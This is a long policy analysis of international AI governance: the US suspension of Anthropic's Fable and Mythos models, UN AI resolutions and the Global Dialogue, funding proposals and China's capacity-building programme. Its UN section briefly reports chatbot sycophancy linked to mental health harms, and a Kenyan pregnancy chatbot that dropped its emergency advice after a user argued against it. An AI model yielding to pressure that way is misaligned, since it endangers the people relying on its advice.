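A regulator has to use a model to test it. Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI safety institute and private testers spent weeks before Fable's launch trying to break its safeguards. Kenya's institute has tested models in Swahili, but it could not have examined Fable between 12 June and 1 July, even if a Kenyan ministry had been about to buy it.

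The suspension would also have disrupted any service that ran on the model. A Swahili health chatbot built on Fable would have stopped working that night, or switched to an older model that perhaps nobody had tested in Swahili. Few organisations can have built anything on Fable in three days, but a similar order against a model that hospitals had used for two years would do far more harm.

Anthropic says Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If Kenya's central bank wants to know whether such a model could break into the country's mobile payment systems, the surest way to find out is to let a trusted team try it. European authorities faced the same difficulty in June, when the EU wanted access to Mythos to study the risks and no European bank had it.

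### Do the restrictions protect the countries they shut out?

Critics sometimes understate the American case for restriction. A foreign intelligence service that obtained Mythos could use it against a hospital in Nairobi as easily as one in Ohio, so keeping the model from such a service protects Kenyans too. Every new user abroad adds a way for the model to leak. Giving a few defenders early access can also help people who never use the model. If engineers at an American company use it to find a flaw in a widely used operating system and the system's maker releases a fix, a Kenyan hospital can install that fix too.

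Relying on foreign partners to find and fix software flaws works less well for software that only one country uses. No foreign partner is likely to examine a patient-record system that a Nairobi contractor wrote for the health ministry. A fix also protects only the hospitals that install it, and they often do so after attackers have learned of the flaw.

CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* adds that restrictions can fail, since China has reportedly gained access to Mythos. If determined attackers get the model anyway, the ban mainly restricts defenders. CEPA also warns that a "trusted" list lets Washington grant or remove access at will and leaves allies competing for places. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a related shift, in which national security officials increasingly decide who may use a model, without open political debate. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's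 embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, argues that the June order undercut the administration's own plan to export American AI.

Both sides have reasonable arguments about Mythos, and a short delay before its wider release seems defensible. The case for blocking Fable was much weaker, because Fable had strong safeguards and the technique that caused the alarm gave users little they couldn't get from other models.

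The plan also did not distinguish between kinds of access, although a government testing a model needs much less access than a customer does. A Kenyan test team could work for a few weeks on a copy that stays on Anthropic's servers, with every request logged. The team would never hold the weights, and Anthropic could end its access immediately if anything looked wrong. A trusted partners plan that offered this kind of access to national AI safety institutes and cyber emergency teams would meet most of the American concerns.

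### Open-weight models as a substitute

A country can avoid having its access withdrawn by downloading an open-weight model. Axios reports that the American framework states it should not be read as restricting open models after release. Washington was separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models, which could matter to governments that accept China's offers of open models.

The gap between open-weight and closed models varies by task. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable on the flaws in the Amazon report, but those flaws were simple, so the result doesn't show that Kimi could do what Mythos does. The gap is clearer in the safety tests by Azime and colleagues, where Gemma 4 31B fell much further behind GPT-5.6 Luna in African languages than in English.

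The computing needed varies just as widely. Gemma 4 31B has about 31 billion parameters, which take up about 16 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each and fit on one good graphics card. The largest open-weight models have around a trillion parameters and need about 500 gigabytes, or roughly eight data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Running eight GPUs for a year uses about 70,000 GPU hours, less than 5% of what the G7's AI Hub says it has deployed in Africa.

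A single server of that size could probably handle the 15,000 questions a day that Kenya's PROMPTS service receives, about one every six seconds. Hiring engineers to maintain the server and clinicians to check the answers may be harder than finding the server.

Regulators can't learn how a closed model such as Fable behaves by testing an open-weight one such as Kimi. Open-weight models are also available to criminals, who can remove the safeguards. A bank that defends itself with open-weight models has roughly the same tools as an ordinary fraudster and weaker ones than an intelligence service that has obtained Mythos.

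An open-weight model is probably most useful to the health ministry as a backup. The ministry could test the hosted model it buys and an open-weight model on the same Swahili questions, and keep the open-weight model ready to run. If an order like the one of 12 June cut off access to the hosted model, the ministry would already know which questions the backup gets wrong and could send those to a nurse.

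## The United Nations: resolutions, funding proposals and the Global Dialogue

Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya were guests at Évian, but they vote on equal terms with the United States in the UN General Assembly, where developing countries hold a large majority. Since 2024 the Assembly has passed two resolutions on AI, adopted a digital compact, and created a yearly meeting and a scientific panel.

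### Two resolutions in 2024

The United States led the first resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*, which passed on 21 March 2024 with more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. China led the second, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, which passed on 1 July with American support and more than 140 co-sponsors.

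| | March 2024, led by the United States | July 2024, led by China |
|---|---|---|
| Main request | Promote safe AI and share its benefits | Help developing countries build AI capacity |
| Safety | Test systems before release, let outsiders report faults afterwards, label AI-generated content | Describes the AI to be shared as "safe, secure and trustworthy", with little on how to check it |
| Help for developing countries | Connectivity, skills and access to technology | Training, joint research, and technology transfer on mutually agreed terms |
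| Companies and markets | Encourages rules that leave room for innovation | Calls for an open and non-discriminatory business environment |

The March resolution is more useful to a ministry that wants to check an imported chatbot. Besides testing and fault reports, it covers languages, which the Code of Conduct leaves out. The Assembly encouraged developers to take account of many languages in their training data, especially for large language models. It also called on countries to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions cite this passage to support outright bans on some uses, such as biometric mass surveillance.

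The July resolution is more useful to a ministry that has no engineers yet. Its phrase about a non-discriminatory business environment probably also refers to American limits on selling advanced chips to China.

The Assembly adopts a text without a vote when no member asks for one. Sponsors usually secure this by negotiating the wording beforehand, which was fairly easy for the American and Chinese texts because they are recommendations, leave out military AI and commit nobody to a sum of money. Each also included something the other side wanted. The American text includes help for poorer countries, and the Chinese text kept the American wording about safety. A government would have found it awkward to vote against safety or help for poorer countries in front of 192 others.

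But a government gives up very little by letting a resolution pass. Less than two years after backing the Chinese resolution, the United States issued the June order against Fable and Mythos.

### The Compact and resolution 79/325

In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement with five objectives, including better international governance of AI. Much of the AI part came from an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023. According to IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance* (2025), this body had already recommended a global dialogue and a scientific panel.

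The advisory body also recommended a Global Fund on AI, but governments were more cautious about this proposal and did not agree to create a fund. In the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, they asked Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the idea into account.

The Assembly took almost another year to settle how the dialogue and the panel would work. On 26 August 2025 it adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, creating the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

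The resolution gives the Dialogue seven themes, including safe AI, capacity building, human rights, and open-source software and models. The capacity-building theme covers access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. Testing would presumably fall under the separate theme of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The resolution also scheduled the first two meetings, one beside the AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2026 and one beside a UN science and technology forum in New York, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). This arrangement helps small delegations cover two events with one trip.

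The Panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, who serve as individuals and don't represent governments. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

The Panel published its preliminary report about a week before the Geneva meeting. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings. The United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15%, and all other countries roughly 10%. The length of software task that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. The Panel also documented links between severe mental health harms and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots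 to agree with their users. The Kenyan pregnancy chatbot that dropped its emergency advice after a user argued against it had a similar fault.

The co-chairs decided to make no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. This protects the Panel's standing with governments that disagree about regulation. But a health ministry that learns from the report that sycophancy is dangerous still has to work out for itself what to demand of a supplier.

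### More than 1,500 submissions

From January 2026 the organisers consulted governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity building first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Most other groups put safety first. Transparency, human oversight and the social, economic and cultural effects of AI also ranked high. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

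The form that the OECD (2026) filled in listed the seven themes and let each respondent choose up to four as priorities for urgent action. Respondents could therefore choose both capacity building and safety, which makes it doubtful that the result shows a disagreement between governments that want AI and citizens who fear it.

A ranking of this kind may mean little. Suppose 80 of 100 governments chose capacity building and 75 chose safety, while 80 of 100 charities chose safety and 75 chose capacity building. The two groups would have different first priorities, although at least 55 respondents in each had chosen both. The ITU's release gives the order of the themes but no percentages, so the real gap could be this small or much larger.

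If every member state had sent one submission, governments would account for only about one in eight submissions. Part of the difference between governments and other respondents may be a difference between poor and rich countries, because most of the world's governments are in developing countries, whereas charities, companies and universities with the staff to answer UN questionnaires are more common in rich ones.

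### What happened in Geneva

The Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN ambassadors of Estonia, Rein Tammsaar, and El Salvador, Egriselda López, co-chaired it. At the close, Tammsaar cited more than 4,200 registered participants and nearly 170 member states. The co-chairs later reported more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The larger participant figure probably includes people who registered but didn't attend. The Dialogue was far bigger than the Friends Group's meeting in March, which 34 members attended.

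Guterres opened by asking for controls on autonomous weapons, a pledge by companies on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable energy for all AI data centres by 2030. The United States sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The European Commission's Roberto Viola asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

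Several speakers raised the issue of access to the best models. Russia's deputy digital minister complained that model developers, cloud providers and chip makers impose restrictions that give some countries exclusive access and create obstacles for others. He offered to share Russia's experience with its own language models, GigaChat and YandexGPT. Russia, which is under Western sanctions, has an obvious interest in the subject, but the June suspension three weeks earlier had given other governments the same worry.

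Chile's science minister called for common standards and said countries had to move "from intention to action", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Romania's delegate welcomed talks between the leading AI powers. López recalled a small country's representative saying, "We are here not to be a footnote."

In his closing speech, Tammsaar said the gap was one "of practical mechanisms" rather than principles. He repeated the Panel's warning that many countries cannot test, audit or oversee AI systems. The co-chairs then published their summary, with four areas where they saw agreement emerging. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office, lists them:

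- AI promises a great deal for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Governments and companies must protect human rights, and children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring everyone together.

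Delegates in Geneva discussed a minimum baseline and common technical standards in a dedicated session on safe and trustworthy AI. But model testing is not one of the four areas, even though most groups outside government had ranked safety first. The co-chairs may have found no agreement on it or counted it under risks and capacity.

### Capacity and safety as competing aims

The two aims mostly support each other, because training people to check models is capacity building. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in October that AI capacity includes the ability to understand, test and evaluate systems in a country's own conditions, so that the country can decide whether to build, buy or use foreign technology (VTC News, *Việt Nam thúc đẩy hợp tác quốc tế, nâng cao năng lực*, 2026). Bąk and colleagues go further and call capacity building the foundation of AI governance.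 They argue that a government without its own experts ends up leaving its lawmaking to foreign consultants and companies.

Safety and access conflict when a safety measure limits who may use a model, as the June order did. A government that puts access to AI first has good reason to distrust safety rules written in Washington, whatever its views on safety.

The other conflict is over money, since a donor can count either cloud credits for start-ups or a team of Swahili-speaking testers as capacity building. A government can rank capacity building first and receive only the credits. The survey does not show which kind of help governments had in mind, but the plans for the UN's network and fund indicate more clearly how the money would be spent.

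### A network of 26 members

On 5 July, the day before the Dialogue opened, the UN launched the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed its cooperation framework at the launch, according to the Shanghai government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). Viet Nam's government and press put the number of initial members at 26, so the others presumably joined without signing that day.

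The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports that the network began as cooperation between Kenya, Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, and an AI ethics centre in Riyadh under UNESCO's auspices. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai was also a founding member and helped organise the network. Over the past year, the Fudan centre has run training on AI ethics, security and international cooperation for officials from the Global South.

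The network connects existing universities and institutes rather than creating a new one. A researcher from Senegal's Cheikh Hamidou Kane Digital University, one of the network's co-facilitators, told the Dialogue that the members had agreed to work on AI skills, access to computing and data, national strategies, local start-ups and companies, and sharing practical uses of AI. He invited governments to nominate centres, and companies and charities to contribute money, expertise and equipment.

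Testing models is not on his list, but members could add it. Kenya could nominate its AI safety institute, which could train staff from Tanzania and Uganda. This would cost little more than travel and some computing time. Governments choose the centres, so nominating one would also let them show what they meant by ranking capacity building first.

A ministry looking for other help can use the UN AI Resource Hub, a website that now has a page for training and fellowships. The ITU, UNESCO and UNDP presented the expanded version in Geneva. UNESCO's Mariya Gabriel said that UN bodies were running 623 initiatives on AI capacity, of which only 87 involved more than one of them. The initiatives had produced 508 AI tools and 498 research products, while training and reports on outcomes came to 152. The UN seems to be better at making tools than at checking whether people have learned to use them.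 These figures come from the automatic transcript and may contain errors, but the pattern matches UNDP's own complaint that training for governments is shallow.

The network's members also met on 28 October in Quang Ninh, at an inter-regional dialogue held by Viet Nam's science ministry and the UN. The dialogue was part of a digital week with about 500 delegates from nearly 30 countries. Jonathan Wallace Baker, who heads UNESCO's office in Viet Nam, asked participants to work out which capabilities countries really need, how regions could cooperate better and who would keep paying, according to Báo Mới's *Đối thoại liên khu vực về nâng cao năng lực* (2026). Tran Anh Tu, a Vietnamese official responsible for AI, proposed practical training for civil servants and companies and joint work on tools for assessing AI governance.

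Viet Nam has practical experience to share here, since its first AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts systems into three levels of risk, requires labels on AI-generated sound, images and video, and divides responsibility between developers, suppliers and the organisations that use a system. A country drafting its own rules could learn more from seven months of enforcing that law than from another statement of principles. The organisers planned to send the meeting's results to the UN as a formal contribution to the next Global Dialogue.

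### The proposed Global Fund on AI

At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion, which would pay for "skills, data, affordable computing power, and inclusive ecosystems" in developing countries, according to the United Nations. He added that this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of the several companies with revenue above $300 billion a year.

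No government or company is known to have pledged money to the fund. Participants in a Geneva meeting straight after the Dialogue called financing the "largest and least-discussed dimension of the AI divide", according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026).

The Secretary-General's earlier report on financing describes several ways to raise money without compulsory contributions. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists the main options.

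| Option | How it would work | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Co-financing | The fund and development banks such as the World Bank pay for projects together | Banks prefer projects that earn money |
| AI development bonds | Investors lend now and donors repay them later | Donors must first make firm pledges |
| Conditional debt relief | A lender cancels debt if the country spends on AI capacity | A poor country may need the money more for clinics |
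| Public–private investment | Public money reduces the risk for investors in local companies | Favours start-ups over regulators |
| Digital assets | Cryptocurrency exchanges and similar firms donate | Income would be hard to predict |

Bonds have worked for vaccines, where governments signed long-term pledges and a financing body borrowed against them. Bonds bring spending forward but still depend on donors, so they would not help a fund without pledges. Debt relief could help sooner, because a lender and a single country could agree on it without waiting for a global fund.

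The report also proposes that payments depend on results. This is a good idea if the results measure ability, for instance if the fund pays after a ministry's staff have tested a system in a local language and published what they found.

Three billion dollars would be a large increase on existing funding, since the G7's AI Hub has published spending of about $3 million. But an equal split among 150 developing economies would give each $20 million, which computing equipment could use up quickly. Testing is cheaper: a team of ten, assuming $50,000 per person, would cost half a million dollars a year, so 1% of the fund could pay for 20 teams for three years. Guterres's list of purposes does not include testing, but it would be easy to add before anyone has paid in.

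The Global South Alliance, a coalition of civil society groups, asked in its *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026) for the Dialogue to build on the fund proposal and support ways to track financing. Tracking would be useful even without the fund, because UNDP, the World Bank, Japan and China all announce AI programmes, but nobody publishes a common list of what they have paid out. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep asking for the money.

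### The case against a forum that only talks

A week before the Geneva meeting, Bąk and colleagues argued that the UN should judge the Dialogue by what follows it, not by attendance. They wanted the first session to end with a few workstreams, named stewards from every region, a reporting cycle, and a formal way for outsiders to submit evidence. They also wanted a standing group on catastrophic risks, where developing countries could help write the risk frameworks.

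Their model was the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members examine each country's human rights record every few years. In an AI version, Tanzania might report that nobody in its health ministry can test a clinical chatbot in Swahili, Kenya might offer to train two people, and members would check at the next review whether Kenya had done so.

The co-chairs' four areas of agreement include no workstream, steward or reporting date. Tammsaar largely accepted this criticism when he relayed a challenge to come to the next session with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments".

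So many governments probably came to the Dialogue because it imposed no obligations. The United States sent only an adviser, and might have sent nobody if the meeting could have assigned it work. Choosing stewards from 193 countries would also have taken up much of the two days. These are good reasons for a first meeting to avoid obligations, but they will be weaker for a second.

The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition focused on economic justice, objects to inequality in the AI economy as well as the lack of follow-up. In a joint statement with the Global South Alliance, *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (Association for Progressive Communications, 2026), it argues that American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, while poorer countries supply the minerals, energy and low-paid labour. The two coalitions wanted the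 Dialogue to commit to ending this "extractivism", holding companies to account, sharing the value of data fairly and building public computing power.

They also asked for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate negotiations that every country must act but richer countries must do more. The Global Digital Justice Forum had made the same request in May in its own submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Applied to safety, the principle could mean that the countries where developers are based pay for testing in the countries that import their models.

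Geneva produced no such commitment, and the United States is very unlikely to agree to one. The best argument for discussing one anyway comes from climate policy. Governments accepted the principle in 1992 after years of discussion, and it shaped the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding targets only for richer countries. The United States never ratified the protocol, however, which limits the argument.

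The five coalitions reported that governments and other participants had few chances to speak to each other directly, and that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little part in the meeting. They asked the UN to help participants from developing countries get visas. Their safety proposals were more specific than the co-chairs' summary. They want common benchmarks that vendors don't control, local evaluations, and minimum levels of performance for each population group before anyone uses AI in clinics, courts or welfare offices. The East African health ministry, for example, needs a minimum score in Swahili.

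*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, compares the national statements from Geneva to assess whether governments share enough ground for a dialogue. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and the statements of Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights either. The scholars also found little about which forum should deal with AI's risks to peace and security.

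Governments could agree and deliver something on one subject, universal access to AI together with the ability to set conditions on it. This fits the survey better than the idea that capacity and safety conflict. A ministry that ranks capacity building first may want both access to chatbots and the power to refuse bad ones.

The scholars defend the Dialogue as a place that connects the G7, the OECD and other bodies and lets governments compare and contest their rules. This benefits countries outside those bodies, such as Tanzania, which has no seat in the G7 or the Friends Group. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were also mostly positive. Several saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance, although others found the talks abstract. One compared the UN's most plausible role to conducting an orchestra. Coordination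 of this kind would be enough for some of the six tasks, such as agreeing common formats for incident reports, but it won't train anybody to test a model.

### New York, May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* announcement. On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. The Panel's next annual report will inform the meeting, which coincides with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. Before then the Panel plans shorter papers on the environment, child safety and how well different governance instruments work.

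The paper on governance instruments may be the most useful to importing countries. If the Panel compared voluntary company reports, procurement rules and laws such as Viet Nam's, a ministry could use the evidence to choose among them without the Panel having to recommend one.

The Panel has a three-year mandate, but the Assembly has so far authorised only this one further session of the Dialogue, and any extension needs a new decision. Consensus would again depend on the United States and China. The Assembly can also decide by vote, however, and the developing countries that put capacity building first have enough votes to extend the Dialogue and give it workstreams and a reporting date.

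## China's capacity-building programme

China led the UN's July 2024 resolution on AI capacity building and has since offered developing countries a programme of its own. It began with a seminar for officials in Shanghai and now includes an international organisation with 38 signatories. Chinese companies also release open-weight models, which have probably helped ministries with little money more than any of China's diplomatic initiatives.

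### From a seminar to an action plan

The seminar opened in early September 2024. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said at the time that China would keep providing "global public goods" such as support for AI in developing countries, according to CGTN's *China pledges support for AI development and global cooperation* (2024).

On 25 September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All in New York, at a meeting that China and Zambia hosted during the General Assembly. The AI Ethics and Governance Institute (2024) describes the plan as implementing the UN resolution and drawing on the Shanghai seminar. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that over 80 countries and international organisations sent high-level representatives. Wang (2024) greeted Serbia's president and ministers from Indonesia and Zambia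 by name in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*.

According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the plan sets out five "visions" and ten actions in response to what the Global South expects. China wrote both lists, although officials from other countries may have had some influence on them through the seminar.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two more texts in 2025. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* opens with a call for global solidarity to realise AI's potential while keeping it safe and reliable. The *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* opens with the claim that AI is "inherently empowering" and calls for its "deep integration" into economic and social development.

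| Part of the programme | Who takes part | Commitment | Money | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 action plan | China, for developing countries | Ten actions | No total known | Newer plans have followed |
| UN Group of Friends | UN member states, with China in a leading role | Sharing experience | None known | An informal group |
| Training courses | Officials and others from developing countries | 5,000 places | No cost given | Announced in July |
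| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 signatories | Training, joint research, common technical standards | No budget known | Has held its first summit |

The UN Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-building is informal, like other UN groups of friends. Its members compare views and can prepare common positions, but they can't bind each other. The United Nations describes one of the group's meetings as an exchange of practical experience on closing the AI divide. A Tanzanian diplomat could use such a meeting to propose safety tests in Swahili, but would need another body to pay for them.

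### Five thousand training places

China has said far more about the number of training places than about the teaching. President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars in July 2026, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also promised to work with ASEAN, the Arab League and the African Union.

An equal split of 5,000 places among about 150 developing economies would give each about 33. If one trainee in ten learned to test a chatbot, each country would have about three people able to do so. That would be a useful start for the East African health ministry, but only if the courses teach testing.

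The 2024 Shanghai seminar came first and fed into the action plan. No public attendance list or timetable is known for it, so outsiders can't tell how many hours went to safety, or whether the participants were engineers, regulators or diplomats. The courses at Fudan University in Shanghai include ethics and security, which suggests that safety has some place in the teaching. China could easily show how much by publishing the timetables.

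Fudan also works with institutions abroad. Fudan University's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time* (2026) describes a July round table on a "Global AI Capacity Development Network", attended by several of the network's member institutions. The network is probably the UN one launched in Geneva twelve days earlier, with its name translated differently. If so, its centres in Senegal or Kenya could ask Fudan for its course materials and add local-language testing.

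### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 at Shanghai's annual AI conference. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026). The organisation will be based in the city. It operates outside the UN system, although Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, according to Caixin Global (2026).

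Eight more countries joined within about two weeks. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Dominica signed on 30 July and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam the next day. By November there were 38 signatories, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru, which gives 26 November as the date the agreement took effect, at least for Russia.

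*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists WAICO's first 37 members: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. It cites a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half the world's population. Their national populations add up to about 40%, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

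No G7 or EU country is a member of WAICO. Its members include some of the poorest countries, such as Mozambique and Sudan, whereas Japan's Friends Group had no low-income members among the 61 countries identified earlier. Kenya and Tanzania have joined WAICO, so it could support a shared test of a Swahili chatbot.

Members make decisions through a Council, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups. According to SESEC, the organisation was still settling its leadership in August. SESEC describes the organisation's three priorities as building capacity, matching countries' needs with suppliers, and supporting the UN's role in AI governance.

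Technical standards may be the most lasting part of the programme. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC, which links the communications authorities of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising standards, making products work together and supporting open-source software among WAICO's main functions. Common standards can help a hospital switch suppliers, but if they closely follow the design of Chinese products, the hospital may find that only Chinese products are compatible. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will be genuinely pluralist or spread Chinese standards in practice.

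The first summit took place in Beijing, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran's delegates proposed a department for AI ethics, and an Iranian official claimed that some other members liked the idea. Another Iranian official asked for affordable access to computing power and models, and warned that technological restrictions widen the gap between countries. Iran has its own interest in making this argument because it is under heavy sanctions.

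A department for ethics could help importing countries by testing products. It could, for example, publish how well Chinese health chatbots perform in members' languages. But an organisation based in Shanghai would then be publishing faults in Chinese companies' products, so the members would probably have to insist on publication in the Council.

### Open models and Chinese hardware

Experts discussed WAICO at a Brookings meeting a week after the signing. Tanner and colleagues report that some of them thought China had built other countries' capacity more through open-source model releases than through diplomatic commitments. This is plausible, since a university in Lusaka, for example, can download a Chinese model without applying for one of the 5,000 places.

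The university's copy would also keep working after an order like the one Washington issued in June. Some companies already use Chinese models, alone or with American ones, where American products are too expensive or hard to obtain.

Depending on a Chinese developer brings different problems. A medical chatbot needs new versions as treatment guidelines change and people find faults, and Beijing can affect whether the developer releases them. Company leaders said in July that the government had not pressed them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, but it was considering export restrictions on advanced models, according to press reports. Commercial pressure also affects releases, and participants at the Brookings meeting saw Chinese companies moving towards a mixture of open and staged releases.

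DeepSeek has not reported to the OECD. A ministry that only downloads models from DeepSeek or another Chinese developer has no contract with that developer, so it can't require test results or warnings about newly found faults, and has to test the models itself.

China can also supply hardware. At the Shanghai conference, Huawei showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which joins 8,192 chips into one system intended for big data centres and for training large models. A ministry might need only eight GPUs to run one of the largest open-weight models, so the system would suit a national computing centre better than a health ministry.

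Practitioners told the Asia Society that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the best international ones. This gap matters much more for training a frontier model than for running a model that answers patients' questions. But engineers have to adapt models to Huawei's chips, and a country that buys the chips has to do some of that work or pay Huawei to do it. The country would then depend on a single foreign company for spare parts and software updates, though a government that rents American cloud servers is no more independent.

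At the same conference, China's planning agency published a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries. It could help a ministry find a product that already works somewhere similar, but it would be more useful if it also included projects that failed.

A ministry can buy an American model and keep a Chinese one as a backup, so its choice is rarely as clear as The Next Web (2026) suggested in June. The article argued that the Global South had "a clear choice" between China's open models and the G7's "trusted partners" plan, on which nobody had consulted those countries. The contrast was fair that week, when Anthropic's newest models were offline.

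### Terms on offer from China and the G7

| | China's programme | The G7's programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda | China writes the plans; WAICO's members decide its work in the Council | G7 governments write the texts; Friends Group members can comment |
| What a country must endorse | For WAICO, an international agreement; for a training place, nothing known | For the Friends Group, the "spirit" of the Hiroshima process |
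| What the country receives | Training, open-weight models, joint research, help in matching needs with suppliers | Cloud credits, mentoring, courses, companies' published reports |
| What safety means | "Beneficial, safe and fair" AI under human control, with respect for national sovereignty | Developers identify and reduce risks, and report on how they do it |

On paper, WAICO gives its members more influence over the agenda than the Friends Group does, because a Council seat gives them a formal role in decisions. The Moroccan Policy Center for the New South argues that the G7 extends its reach to non-members through looser arrangements that are not fully inclusive, which raises questions about legitimacy. WAICO avoids that problem, but its members' influence will depend largely on how the Council votes and whether smaller members can put forward proposals that China dislikes. If China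 pays for most of the Secretariat, it will have a lot of influence whatever the voting rules are.

China asks WAICO members to sign an agreement based on the purposes of the UN Charter, while Friends Group members only declare support. The agreement's principles are broad enough for almost any government to accept, though, and SESEC reports that any state can join. According to SESEC's summary, WAICO's stated principles include respect for national sovereignty and for the diversity of civilisations. Governments that dislike outside criticism of their human rights record may prefer that language to the G7's.

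The two programmes also provide different things. Cloud credits from the G7's AI Hub help a start-up for some months, but it keeps no copy of the model it used unless that model was open. A downloaded model lasts longer but comes without mentors or introductions to investors.

In Chinese, the word *anquan* means both safety and security. A course on AI *anquan* could therefore cover dangerous medical advice, data theft, or content that a government considers a threat to stability. In July, Xi asked for greater awareness of AI's risks and for humans to stay in control. He also objected to "overstretching" the idea of national security and putting one country's security above that of others, according to Semafor. The objection was aimed at American restrictions, and a Kenyan official who had followed the June suspension might well agree with it.

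The two sides agree more about the risks than their speeches suggest. Participants at the Brookings meeting pointed out that Chinese AI law uses the same categories as the international safety reports: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. China issued an action plan on the ethical governance of AI at the July conference, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). But neither China's general principles nor the G7's Code, as CAIDP summarises it, sets a minimum standard for a model's answers in the language of the country that imports it.

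### Should development come first?

The Chinese government bases its argument on unequal access to AI. It calls AI an international public good, and argues that poorer countries need access to it and the skills to use it before they can share in the benefits or help make the rules. The UN Panel's figures on computing power support the point about unequal access. Guterres made a related point in Shanghai, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

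The June suspension strengthened this argument, and Chinese officials can add that people learn to test AI by building it. But the argument is weaker on timing, because health workers and patients are already using chatbots. The same course can train 33 people to build applications and three of them to check the results. China's 2025 governance plan treats AI's potential and its safety as goals to pursue together, so adding training in checking results would fit China's own policy.

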